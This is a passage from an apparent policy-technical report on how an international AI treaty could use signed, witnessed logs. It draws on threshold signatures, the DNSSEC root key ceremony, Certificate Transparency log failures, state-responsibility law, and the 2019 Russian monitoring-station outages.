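The sum is what a single signer with key 10 and random number 9 would have produced, so readers can check the signature with one public key and ordinary software. In the version compatible with Ed25519, a common signature format, the signature is 64 bytes long no matter how many holders took part.

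The signers must never reuse their random numbers. If B used its 4 again for a head with c = 9, its part would be 292. Anyone could then subtract B's earlier part, 228, and divide the result, 64, by the difference between the two values of c to get twice B's share. Connolly and colleagues therefore require signers to delete the numbers after one use.

The coordinator learns no secrets and cannot forge a signature, even with the help of one corrupt holder. A could therefore act as coordinator, and it has an incentive to do so because it wants its heads signed. But A would then choose which two holders to ask.

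### The root key ceremony

The best-documented case of many people guarding one key comes from the domain name system, which computers use to look up a website's address from its name. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, and these signatures all ultimately depend on one root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) looks after that key. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, and relies on ICANN's staff and buildings. It carries out the IANA functions and publishes its records under the IANA name.

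PTI keeps copies of the key at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. About four times a year, a group meets at one of them to sign the keys that another company, Verisign, will use for the next quarter. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles:

- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
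- Two safe controllers open the two safes, one with the signing devices and one with the smart cards that activate them.
- Three of the site's seven crypto officers unlock their deposit boxes, take out their cards and activate a device.

The officers come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. The 14 now serving at the two sites come from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. Each officer takes home a metal key to a deposit box that holds the card in a sealed bag.

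Seven more outsiders hold recovery shares. If every signing device failed, five of them could reconstruct the key that encrypts the backups, but they would also need the backups, which PTI keeps. They store their shares in different parts of the world and must prove once a year that they still have them. A Chinese engineer has held one of the shares since 2010, and a Russian served as a crypto officer until 2023.

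Anyone can follow the proceedings. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* provides a recording of the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, and the script as proposed and as annotated on the day. It also includes the signing computer's operating system, the system's hash, and the computer's logs. When PTI destroyed two old signing devices in August, it published a certificate of their destruction on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* page.

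Each signing device in the ceremony contains the whole root key, and the three cards only switch the device on, so this is not threshold signing. The cards have a PIN, but IANA's published *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card.

### What rivals could copy

Everything needed to use the root key, including the officers' cards, is thus inside a building that the host controls. The main obstacle to the host using the key is the officers' metal keys. But if the officers cannot come and the existing signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells the host's staff to film the event and drill the boxes open. If neither site is accessible, staff can generate a temporary key elsewhere and publish it as the new root key.

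That is sensible for a service that much of the world relies on constantly, but it means the officers cannot physically prevent the host from signing. They would find out afterward, from a drilled box or a broken seal, and could then raise the alarm, so the safeguard relies heavily on the host's reputation.

PTI calculates that if five percent of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. This assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', but four of the seven people at a ceremony work for the host. If the host were dishonest and told its staff to cooperate, only the officers could prevent misuse, and the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. Allied governments that each held part of a key would be no more independent of each other than colleagues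 are.

Rival states could still usefully copy several practices when they first generate a joint key. A script published in advance would let each delegation's experts raise objections, and recordings from several cameras would let governments that did not attend check what happened. A yearly inventory would show whether any holder had lost its share.

The parties to an agreement should not keep all the key shares in one host country. China is unlikely to leave its share of a treaty key in a safe in Virginia, the United States is unlikely to leave its share in Beijing, and officials might not get visas during a crisis. With FROST, a threshold signature scheme, each state could keep its share at home, in a device it had built or bought itself, and take part in signing over the internet. The messages between signers do not have to be secret, but the signers must be able to tell who sent them.

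### A joint key or separate cosignatures

A joint key would do much the same job as the witnesses' cosignatures, where each witness signs with its own key and readers count the signatures. With three holders or witnesses, of whom two must sign, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Joint key | Separate cosignatures |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop signing | Any two holders, or one chosen signer for a single attempt | Any two witnesses |
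| Does a forgery name its authors? | No | Yes |
| Replacing a member | The holders make new shares, and the public key can stay the same | Every reader updates its list of keys |
| Do signers remember earlier heads? | Only if someone adds that to their software | Yes, the witness protocol requires it |

A FROST attempt fails if either chosen signer drops out or sends a faulty part of the signature. The coordinator can identify a faulty part by checking it against that signer's public value, then start again with another signer. A missing reply is harder to attribute, and Connolly and colleagues leave it to the application to detect. Separate cosignatures avoid these restarts because the operator asks all the witnesses at once and uses whichever replies arrive.

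**Identifying the signers.** Suppose B and the neutral state secretly sign a false head. The signature would look the same if the agency had been one of the two signers, so the agency would be equally suspect and could not clear itself. The partial signatures would identify the culprits, but only those who ran the protocol have them, and forgers would be unlikely to publish them. Separate cosignatures would show who signed.

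The problem gets worse if the treaty splits A's own signing key. At present, two conflicting heads with A's signature show that A's key signed both. If A, B and the agency each held a share of that key and any two could sign, A could say that the other two had framed it. A treaty that uses a joint key should therefore require A to sign every head with a separate key that only A holds.

The joint key has an advantage when members are replaced. If the neutral state leaves the treaty, the remaining holders can add a random line that starts at zero, such as 4x, to the old line, 10 + 6x. The new line, 10 + 10x, still starts at 10, so the public key stays the same. The shares become 20, 30 and 40, and a new member gets the 40. The departing state's old share, 28, is useless in combination with a new one.

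But the departed state's old share still works with another old share. If B has kept its old share, 16, B and the departed state can reconstruct the key. No one can prove that a rival has deleted an old share, so if a state leaves the treaty on bad terms, the remaining members should create a new joint key. Removing a witness's key from the readers' lists is more work, but readers will then ignore its later cosignatures, whatever it has kept.

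FROST does not compare a new head with earlier ones. Connolly and colleagues leave such checks to the application, and recommend that signers check each message so that they do not approve arbitrary ones. Suppose that A has two versions of its log, one for B and one for country C. At noon, A asks B and the agency to sign the head of the first. An hour later, it asks the agency and the neutral state to sign the head of the second. If the agency's device checks only that the request is well formed, and does not compare the head with the one it signed earlier, A gets two valid joint signatures on conflicting heads without anyone stealing a share or breaking the cryptography.

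If the agency's device had a record of the first head, it would not sign the second. But if the threshold is too low, A could still get both versions signed by taking them to separate groups of share holders. The quorum rule for witnesses therefore applies to share holders too, and each must keep the same record that a witness keeps.

The root key ceremony shows that a group can follow every rule and still sign several alternative versions. IANA is changing the root key, and the November ceremony produced four signing logs with timestamps less than 15 minutes apart, labelled "forward", "extend" and, twice, "back-out". For the first such change, ICANN planned to have several back-out versions signed at each ceremony so that it could reverse course immediately without holding another. The four runs in November appear to serve the same purpose. This is prudent in the naming system because only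 one version goes into use, but four alternative heads for the same day of a treaty log would be forks.

On balance, separate cosignatures suit a treaty better than a joint signature. A joint signature is attractive when billions of browsers have to check it, but a few dozen governments can easily check ten signatures of 64 bytes each. Splitting a key makes more sense within a single party. The agency could divide its cosigning key among three of its offices, so that a bribed official or a burglar at one office could not sign alone. The signature would not show which offices had taken part, but this would not matter because the agency would answer for all of them. Each office would still need its own record of the last head.

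### Quantum computers

FROST offers no protection against a large quantum computer, as Connolly and colleagues acknowledge. Someone with such a machine could work out the joint private key from the public key and forge log heads without any of the key shares. The root key of the Domain Name System, a 2,048-bit RSA key, has the same weakness.

ML-DSA, a signature scheme the US government standardized in 2024, is meant to resist quantum computers, but its key is harder to split. An ML-DSA signer discards any attempt that might reveal something about the key, and tries again. The parties holding shares of the key would have to decide jointly which attempts to discard, without revealing those attempts to each other. Cryptographers have designed threshold versions that do this, but they are more complicated than FROST.

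Separate cosignatures avoid the difficulty, because each witness can use ML-DSA in its ordinary form. Kong and colleagues note that even *CTng*, whose monitors sign heads jointly, could do without a true threshold scheme, because a set of signatures would work equally well if enough monitors signed the same head with their own keys. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, so ten would add about 24 kilobytes to each head. A treaty log that published one head a day could easily handle that. Each witness could also switch to the new scheme when it was ready, as long as readers added its new key to their lists.

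## Conflicting signed heads as evidence of a violation

Suppose B and C compare their heads of A's log and find a fork. Before they can accuse A of cheating, they have to establish that:

1. both signatures are valid under A's key, and the two heads cannot belong to one list
2. nobody but A could have used the key
3. no accident explains the fork
4. the fork hid something that the treaty forbids

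Anyone with A's public key can quickly check the signatures, but the check can't show who operated the signing device or what they intended. A thief or a badly configured server may have signed one of the heads. A may also have forked the log to hide a military project that stayed within the treaty's limits on AI, in which case it broke only its duty to keep a single log. An agreement should treat forking the log and exceeding a limit on AI as separate breaches, because the other parties can prove a faulty log far more easily than a forbidden training run.

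No government has had to judge such a case yet, but the makers of web browsers have judged several.

### Trust Asia 2021

Trust Asia, a Chinese certificate company, runs logs for Certificate Transparency. On 4 November 2020, Ayer (2020) reported in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs* that the company had signed two tree heads (STHs) for its 2021 log that no consistency proof could connect. It had signed one at 12:21 UTC for 228,935 entries and the other about two hours later for 455,962. Ayer's monitoring service had downloaded the entries, so he could calculate the root that the log should have had at 228,935 entries, and it did not match the root in the signed head. When Trust Asia asked how to confirm this, he sent a command for a public checking program.

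Kurt Roeckx, who had kept his own collection of the log's heads, reported that the log had signed a correct head, for 454,600 entries, a third of a second after the faulty one, although it normally signed only about one a minute. His collection also showed that the log had passed 228,935 entries two weeks earlier, on 21 October.

Trust Asia explained the error within three days. After some unexplained failures in October, its engineers had cloned the production system to run stress tests on the copy. They gave the test machines the address of a production database that servers use to find each other, and did not isolate the network properly. Some certificates meant for the real log ended up in the test database. Servers normally reject requests for an unfamiliar tree, but the cloned tree had the same identifier as the original, so the production servers could not tell them apart, according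 to Al Cutter, another participant in the discussion. The engineers saw many errors on the evening of 4 November and blamed a burst of traffic, but found the misconnected machine the next day.

Outside evidence supports this account. The last entries in the test copies of two sister logs dated from 02:32 UTC on 21 October. Roeckx had collected signed heads before anyone knew there would be a dispute, and they show the 2021 log growing from 228,924 to 228,947 entries between 02:30 and 02:34 that morning. A clone made at that time would have had almost exactly the size given in the faulty head.

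But Trust Asia wrote that the misconnected machine went online at about 21:40 China time on 4 November, some 80 minutes after the faulty head's timestamp of 20:21. Nobody in the discussion asked about this discrepancy. The engineers may have misjudged the time, or they may have connected another machine earlier. Chrome didn't need to find out because it was going to stop relying on the log anyway, but inspectors deciding whether a state had cheated would have to ask.

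Chrome retired the 2021 log and its 2020 counterpart, which had the same fault, from 1 December. Trust Asia built a replacement for the 2021 log, and *Add new TrustAsia CT2021 CT Log as Qualified* (O'Brien, 2021) added it to Chrome in May.

Witnesses would have contained the error. A minute before the faulty head, the log had signed a head for 454,589 entries, and any witness that had cosigned it would have refused the faulty one, which covered only 228,935. A treaty could reasonably regard a conflicting head without cosignatures as less serious than a fork in which both versions have a quorum, because such a fork also requires dishonest or faulty witnesses. Investigators should also count the heads on each side, since a long deception needs many, while a misconnected server may produce only one or two before somebody notices.

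### Yeti 2022

In June 2021, Ayer's service raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, because the first 65,569,149 entries did not produce the root that DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066 by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until the result matched a hash in the tree (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer 2021). DigiCert confirmed that one bit had changed before it signed the head. The likely cause was a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

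DigiCert could not repair the log because it had no way to find a certificate that matched the damaged hash. It could have calculated and signed the correct root, but it had already signed a different root for the same tree size, so doing so would have created a fork.

If one bit of a hash in a treaty log flipped, A could not produce a record that matched the hash, and B would suspect A of hiding the real record. Ayer's test could clear A by showing that the hash of A's record differs from the logged hash by only one bit. The chance that a substitute record's hash would differ by exactly one bit is 256 in 2^256, which is effectively zero, so a one-bit difference shows that the record is the original.

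The test is less helpful if the bit flips before the operator hashes the entry, as happened to another DigiCert log, Nessie 2024, because the hash then matches the damaged entry. In ordinary text encoding the digits 9 and 1 differ by one bit, so "90,000 chips" could become "10,000 chips" by accident, and nobody could distinguish the error from a lie. If the laboratory had signed the entry before submitting it, the signature would expose the change.

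### Why Chrome ignores intent

Chrome retired all of these logs. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, about a log whose signing key attackers may have stolen, O'Brien (2020) explained that Chrome responds to nearly every incident as if it were intentional because it cannot distinguish accidents from intentional misbehavior.

Chrome's response is mild. It accepts a certificate as long as at least one of the logs that issued a promise to publish it is still in good standing. Promises issued by a log before its retirement still count toward the required total. According to Ayer, seven logs had failed before Yeti 2022 without any effect on web users. Chrome still responds in the same way, and it retired the Yeti 2025 log for "unrecoverable errors" (*Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez, 2025).

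Log retirements occasionally cause trouble. In May 2022, after the changes announced in *Retiring several Google CT logs in Chrome on 01 May 2022* (O'Brien, 2022), Chrome blocked a website because Chrome had retired all four logs behind the site's certificate, including Yeti 2022. The owner needed a new certificate.

Chrome also doesn't have to prove anything to remove a log, because Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows it to do so at any time and for any reason. The operator loses its place on Chrome's list but can apply again, as Trust Asia did.

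A faulty log is much harder to discard under a treaty, because A's log may be the only record of A's AI activity. Treating every accident as intentional could also make the agreement collapse. Competent companies have broken several certificate logs by mistake, so parties to a treaty with dozens of logs should expect the same to happen eventually.

An agreement could still copy the technical half of Chrome's rule. The log would close after any fork, whatever the cause. A would open a new log and copy in the old entries, and the other parties would check those entries against the heads and mirrors they already held. They would decide as a separate matter whether A had cheated.

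### Framing a rival

If every fork counted as cheating, B would have a reason to steal A's signing key. B could use the key to sign a false head for seven entries, then publish that head next to the real one. Both signatures would be valid, which would give B a pretext for leaving the treaty.

A could point out that the false head had no quorum of cosignatures. B would also have to show the entries behind the false head. B could invent them, but if laboratories signed their own entries, B would need to steal the laboratories' keys too.

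B would also have to explain where it got the head. If B says in December that A sent it the head in March, the other parties can ask why B did not circulate it then. The agreement could exclude any head that a party had held for more than a few days without circulating it, unless A had cut that party off.

Conversely, A can fork its log on purpose and then claim that a thief used its key. To discourage this excuse, A should have to stop using the key at once and let inspectors examine the signing device and the records of who had access to it.

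B might be tempted to punish A before anyone has established the facts, for instance by exceeding its own limits. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules on this in its articles on state responsibility (2001). Under Article 22, a state may be excused for breaking an obligation if it does so as a countermeasure against another state's wrongful act. If A turned out to be the victim of a theft, B could lose that excuse and be in breach itself.

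### What an agreement could require

The simplest rule would make any fork a breach, whatever caused it. B would not have to prove what A intended, which it could hardly ever do without A's internal papers. The rule would also give A a reason to keep its test systems separate from its production systems. It would be tolerable only if the automatic penalty were small, such as paying for extra inspections, because the penalty would fall on some innocent states.

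Under international law, signing conflicting heads can be a violation even if the state did not mean to do it, unless the obligation refers to intent. But the state may plead force majeure, which Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility defines as an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A fault caused by a cosmic ray might qualify, but one caused by a cloned server would not, since the state's own engineers would have built the server and connected it to the wrong database. The agreement could rule out the plea for hardware faults by making each party accept the risk of them. An operator can reduce that risk by recalculating the root on a separate machine before signing.

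Google expects log operators to keep a public mailing list informed while they fix a problem. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) also lists incident reports among the requirements and gives Chrome's engineers a goal of responding within 24 hours. Trust Asia's report took less than three days, so a two-week deadline for explanations would be generous even for a government.

A could use those two weeks to stage an accident by building a clone and backdating its files. It should therefore have to send the other parties hashes of its server records, configuration files and disk images within a day, before it knows what they will ask for. A could still prepare an excuse in advance by leaving a misconfigured test system running for months, then forking the log and blaming that system, so inspectors need to examine the log entries as well as the explanation.

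Inspectors can find the first difference between the two versions without reading the whole log. They start at the two roots and work down, following the leftmost branch on which the hashes differ. In the seven-entry example, the hashes for k match but those for l differ. Below l, the hashes for i differ, and below i, the hashes for e match but those for f differ. The sixth entry is therefore the first that A changed. This takes about 30 steps for a billion entries, and would have taken 18 for Trust Asia's faulty head.

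The inspectors then ask for the original records behind both versions from that point on. After an accident like Trust Asia's, the versions would match up to the moment of cloning, and one would contain test data after it. If one version records a training run in the north and the other records the same run in the south, a cloned server is a poor explanation. Losing the records behind either version should count against A. A should also have to copy any genuine entries from both versions into the new log, since an accident can send real records to the wrong database.

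**Graded responses.** The parties could then match the response to what the inspectors find:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A cloning mistake or hardware fault, with all records present | A closes the log and opens a new one |
| A stolen key | A also replaces the key, and inspectors check how it stores the new one |
| No explanation by the deadline, or missing records | A has breached its record-keeping duties and pays for more frequent inspections |
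| Conflicting records of AI activity | Inspectors visit the sites named in both versions, and the treaty's board decides whether A exceeded its limits |

A state could abuse the mildest response by having one accident after another. The agreement might allow two accidents in five years and treat a third as a breach of the record-keeping duties.

### When a company runs the log

A government may deny responsibility by saying that a private laboratory forked its own log. Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The UN General Assembly only took note of the articles, but lawyers generally treat them as customary law, according to an introduction to the text. Customary law binds states even without a treaty.

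If A's technology ministry signs the heads, A is responsible for them, even if an official disobeyed orders. A is also responsible if its law gives a company governmental authority, such as the power to certify AI activity on the state's behalf, and the company forks the log while exercising that authority.

An ordinary laboratory that keeps its own log is a harder case. A would be responsible if the laboratory acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have applied this test strictly. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and supported the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for all their abuses, because there was no proof that it had controlled the operations in question. By that reasoning, A would not be responsible for a fork merely because it had funded the laboratory. A could become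 responsible later if it acknowledged the laboratory's conduct and adopted it as its own.

A may also be responsible for its own negligence. A state that fails to protect an embassy is responsible for that failure, even though it is not responsible for the acts of the private citizens who storm it. If the agreement required A to supervise its laboratories' logs, B could argue that A had failed to do so. A and B would then have a long dispute about how much supervision was enough.

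The agreement can avoid most of this by making each state responsible for every head signed with a key the treaty lists for that state, whoever holds the key. A would then have to write matching duties into its law and recover any costs from the laboratory. B would deal only with A's government and would not have to find out who gave the order.

### How existing treaties handle disputes

When a state is suspected of violating an arms-control treaty, the first step is usually to request an explanation. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, the state would have 48 hours to answer. Another party could ask for an inspection of the site, which would go ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council voted for it. If the request was abusive, the council could make the state that filed it pay for the preparations, and could suspend that state's right to request inspections. An AI agreement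 could apply similar penalties to a state caught forging a head.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. This suits a fork better than requiring a vote to approve the inspection, because every member can check the two heads for itself, which leaves the council little to decide. States might not use this right, though. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

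Negotiators must also decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, just as two conflicting heads do not show whether the cause was deception or a cloned server. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. For AI, Daley envisages the parties agreeing in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

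An agreement between two states may have no council to vote. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, a joint commission could not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Much of the American evidence was secret, so other governments had to decide whom to believe. If the evidence had been two conflicting signed heads, the United States could have published them for every government to check. Russia could still have blamed a test server for the conflict.

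## Withheld entries, missed deadlines and blocked channels

A state with something to hide can send nothing instead of signing two conflicting heads. Its rivals then have no pair of signatures to publish. They can complain that nothing arrived, but the state can reply that it sent everything, or that a cable broke, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The gap may also disappear once the missing data turns up, whereas a fork remains provable for years.

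Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures of web certificate logs from 2016 to 2025. In 16, the operator published certificates late, never published them, or let the log go offline for days. Only four involved forked logs, which presented conflicting heads. Treaty inspectors should therefore expect to deal mostly with late entries, missing entries and outages, many of them innocent.

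### What can be missing

How much A gains from silence depends on what it holds back from B:

| What B experiences | What A can still change | What B can do |
|---|---|---|
| A promised to add an entry and never does | Whether the event is on record at all | Show others the promise |
| A new head arrives, but A withholds the entries | Nothing, because the head fixes them | Demand the entries |
| A keeps sending an old head | Everything since that head, unless someone else has a newer one | Check the date |
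| No head arrives | Everything since the last head | Point to the schedule, if there is one |

B can prove that A broke a promise to log an entry if B has the signed promise, a head dated after the deadline, and every entry under that head. Anyone can then hash the entries, confirm that they produce the signed root, and see that the promised entry is absent. If A withholds the entries, B has only the promise and A's failure to answer.

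In a treaty, whoever holds the promise must also be willing to report that it was broken. A laboratory in A is unlikely to report its own government for dropping an entry. Inspectors could submit entries themselves, for example a note that they saw a certain cluster running on a certain day, and retain A's promises to log them.

Old heads can reach readers by accident. McGee (2024), in *get-sth inconsistent in nimbus2024*, described asking a certificate log for its head every minute and sometimes getting one that was older and smaller than the last. McGee suspected that the log's servers or caches had fallen out of step. Every signature was valid, so a reader who asked only once might have received the old head and had no reason to doubt it. The dates in witnesses' cosignatures solve this problem if the reader's clock is right.

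### Aviator's missed deadline

In October 2016, one of Google's own certificate logs, Aviator, missed its 24-hour publication deadline, which engineers call the maximum merge delay.

*Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) reported that a few heavy users had submitted an unusually large number of certificates over six hours, and that the log's protection against flooding had not activated in time. The delay in adding certificates to the log rose from its normal level of about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours. The ranges of entries listed in the report add up to about 182,500 late certificates. While clearing the backlog, Google's engineers also closed the log to some submissions for almost five hours without announcing it.

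Ben Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued in the discussion that nobody could comply with Chrome's rules. He said that if valid certificates arrived faster than a log could process them, the operator would have to publish late or stop accepting them, and both broke the rules. Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, disagreed, saying that an operator could turn submissions away and count the time as downtime, of which the rules allowed one percent.

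Sleevi did not think the delay had done much harm. Google had eventually published every certificate, so a bad one could have stayed hidden for only 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed. *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that Chrome would not disqualify the log, because zero tolerance would make running a log too risky. Google's log team agreed to freeze Aviator anyway, to answer suspicions that Chrome was favoring its own company. Aviator stopped accepting certificates on 1 December 2016, but *Upcoming CT Log Shutdown* (Sleevi, 2016) confirmed that the log's existing promises would still count.

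Google was also to publish a final head for the frozen log. If that head did not cover a promised certificate, Chrome would treat the omission like a fork and disqualify Aviator immediately. A treaty log that closes at the end of a reporting period could have the same rule, so that A could not leave a promise unfulfilled indefinitely.

Chrome has continued to distinguish between logs that publish promised certificates late and logs that never publish them. By Ayer's count, none of the five missed deadlines ended a log, but all six cases in which promised certificates never appeared did. Three of the five outages that lasted several days also ended logs.

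Many of these failures occurred because the software issued a promise first and added the certificate to the tree later, so a backlog could build up or a certificate could get lost in between. Ayer recommends that a log reply only after its operator has signed and stored a new head that covers the certificate. Submissions then slow down automatically when the log is busy. A treaty log could easily work this way, replying with an inclusion proof instead of a promise.

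Chrome's current requirements for logs include 99 percent availability and no missed deadlines, according to Acer's October 2025 summary. Chrome's monitoring software checks whether logs respond, whether they include the certificates they should, and whether their heads are consistent. It runs some checks almost continuously and publishes availability figures every day. When an alarm goes off, an engineer also checks whether Chrome's own monitoring is at fault. Before removing a log, Chrome assesses what the removal would break.

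Availability of 99 percent allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Sleevi called this relatively generous, but said downtime needed some limit because operators could use it to hide mistakes.

### Heads on a schedule

A publication deadline is useful only if the reader knows when to expect a head. If A signs one only when it has something to log and B hears nothing for ten days, B can't tell whether A's data centers were idle or A is deciding what to leave out. With a numbered head due every day at noon, B knows at once that number 212 is missing.

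A must send the head even if there are no new entries. The head will then have the same size and root as the previous day's, with a new number and date. A regular schedule also conceals when A's laboratories are busy, although the size still shows how many entries they made. If that is sensitive, A can add dummy entries so that every day has the same number of entries, and let inspectors open a sample of them.

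The deadline for entries has to be longer than the interval between heads. If A signs one head a day at noon, an event at 11:59 that misses that day's head must wait just over 24 hours for the next one, so it cannot meet a 24-hour deadline. If the operator needs up to a day to process an entry, then in the worst case an event just after noon on Monday is ready just after noon on Tuesday and appears under Wednesday's head. The deadline should therefore be 48 hours.

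### Signing only after receiving the entries

A could keep to the schedule without logging anything. Take the seven-entry log again, and suppose B's witness last signed the head k, which covers four entries. A picks 32 random bytes, calls them l, and computes:

```
root  =  H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)
```

A signs the hash of k and l as the root of a log with seven entries and sends l as the consistency proof. B hashes k and l, gets the same root, and cosigns, even though the last three entries do not exist. A cannot invent them later, because it would have to find entries that hash to l. But A has met its deadline, and if somebody asks to see the entries, it can blame a disk failure.

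A mirror prevents this if it signs only after receiving the entries. It downloads the three new ones, hashes them, and compares the result with l. If A sends nothing, or something that does not match, the mirror does not sign. The monitors in *CTng* also check the entries before contributing to a joint signature. Chrome's plans for its new certificates include a mirror's cosignature.

Mirroring takes little storage when the entries are hashes, since a million entries a day would come to 32 megabytes. Having a mirror also makes an operator's later outages less important. Sleevi was not worried about Aviator's availability once it was frozen, because Chrome had a copy, and anyone else could make one and supply inclusion proofs from it.

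A treaty could require a mirror's signature in addition to the witnesses' quorum. If there were only one mirror, whoever ran it could block A's log, so there should be at least two, and a signature from any one of them would be enough. The records behind the hashes would still be in A, which could withhold them as Iran withheld its camera recordings.

### The Russian stations in August 2019

The best-known case of a treaty's monitoring stations stopping sending data followed an explosion on 8 August 2019 at Nyonoksa, a Russian missile test site on the White Sea. The explosion killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) concludes that the missile carried a reactor and that a runaway nuclear reaction occurred while a crew was recovering the missile.

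Russia hosted seven working stations that sampled the air for radioactive particles on behalf of the test-ban organization, the CTBTO. By 13 August only two of them were sending data, according to Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*. The CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, published a simulation of where the wind would have carried any radioactive plume. University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* compares the simulation with the outages:

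| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Sending again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Not by 23 August |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Not by 23 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Not by 23 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the map | By 20 August |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not stated | By 20 August |

Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, named all five stations and noted that only Peleduy and Bilibino had resumed sending data. By then, Dubna and Kirov had sent none for almost two weeks.

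Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". On 20 August, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending the data was voluntary and that the organization's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. Ryabkov had a legal argument because the test-ban treaty was not in force, but Russia would not have needed that argument if the stations had only had network problems.

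According to TASS, Zerbo announced the same day that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling" their data, which means sending what they had stored during the outage. He also praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation". Backfilling is useful, but the Russian operators could have examined the data before Vienna received it. The stations' signatures would show whether anyone had altered the data after signing, but not whether the stations had signed it on the day it was supposedly recorded.

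Whether the outages look deliberate depends partly on whether the stations could have failed together by accident. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cited a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five independent failures within days of each other were extraordinarily unlikely. For example, if each of seven stations is down 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least five are down at any given moment is about one in 15 million. But stations that share a network can fail together, and if a fault in the shared part takes them all down one day in a thousand, the chance rises to about one in a thousand.

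The dates are harder to explain innocently. A single network fault would probably have hit all the stations at once, but these failed at least three days apart, and three of them stopped at about the time the plume would have arrived. Russia's defense ministry ran the stations and had carried out the missile test, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

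Some evidence weighs against a deliberate shutdown. Bilibino lay well outside the simulated plume. Peleduy may have been down for repairs, since CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2022) lists it among the stations that received new equipment that year, without giving a date. The same report mentions long-running data problems at four stations around the world and customs delays that held up repairs. A deliberate shutdown of at least the three western and Siberian stations in the plume's path still seems likely, but the CTBTO had no way to prove it.

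One seismic and three infrasound stations recorded the explosion despite the shutdown. Bloomberg's *Russia’s Last Nuclear Mishap Shows Cover-Ups Are Becoming Harder* (2019) quotes the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis as saying that four stations in other countries had detected the blast. But these instruments could not identify the radioactive material, and knowing what it was would have helped foreign experts work out what kind of engine had exploded. In the simulation, the plume first reached a station outside Russia on 18 August, at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia.

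Russia's weather service, another branch of the government, eventually supplied part of the answer. By 26 August, it had reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, which indicated nuclear fission. It later deleted the statement. Pollack noted that the isotopes confirmed a reactor was probably involved but revealed little else about the engine.

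The case suggests a way to test whether an operator's excuse is genuine. If Russia's network had failed, an operator at Dubna could still have read a hash of each day's data to Vienna over the telephone and sent the data weeks later. An operator who refused to call could not credibly have blamed the network.

### Getting a head out of a country

The CTBTO needs a much larger network than an AI treaty would need for its log heads. Its stations and data center exchange more than 30 gigabytes a day, and staff in Vienna monitor the incoming data. The CTBTO's *building a cost-effective, resilient and secure network in Today's world* (2025) describes more than 600 links in over 100 countries, including some in polar regions. The network has operated since 1998 and is now in its third generation. The organization expects to move to a fourth by 2028.

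The network has always used more than one kind of link. *The Global Communication Infrastructure of the International Monitoring System*, which describes an earlier stage, lists six satellites, leased data lines, and encrypted internet connections. A typical station sent its data by satellite to a ground hub, and from there the data went by cable to Vienna. According to CTBTO's *One hundredth satellite earth station installed*, the design target was 99.5 percent availability, which allows about 44 hours of outage a year. For the next generation, Araujo, in *Next Generations of the Global Communications Infrastructure (GCI)*, suggested using low-orbit satellites as the main link at some stations, with a conventional satellite or another link as a backup.

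A treaty log can use much simpler backups. For a log of a billion entries, a new head and its consistency proof are at most about 1.6 kilobytes as text. The Iridium satellite phone network carries 2,400 bits a second, according to UNAVCO's *Satellite Communications Summary*, so it could send both in about five seconds. Shortwave radio or a courier would also work.

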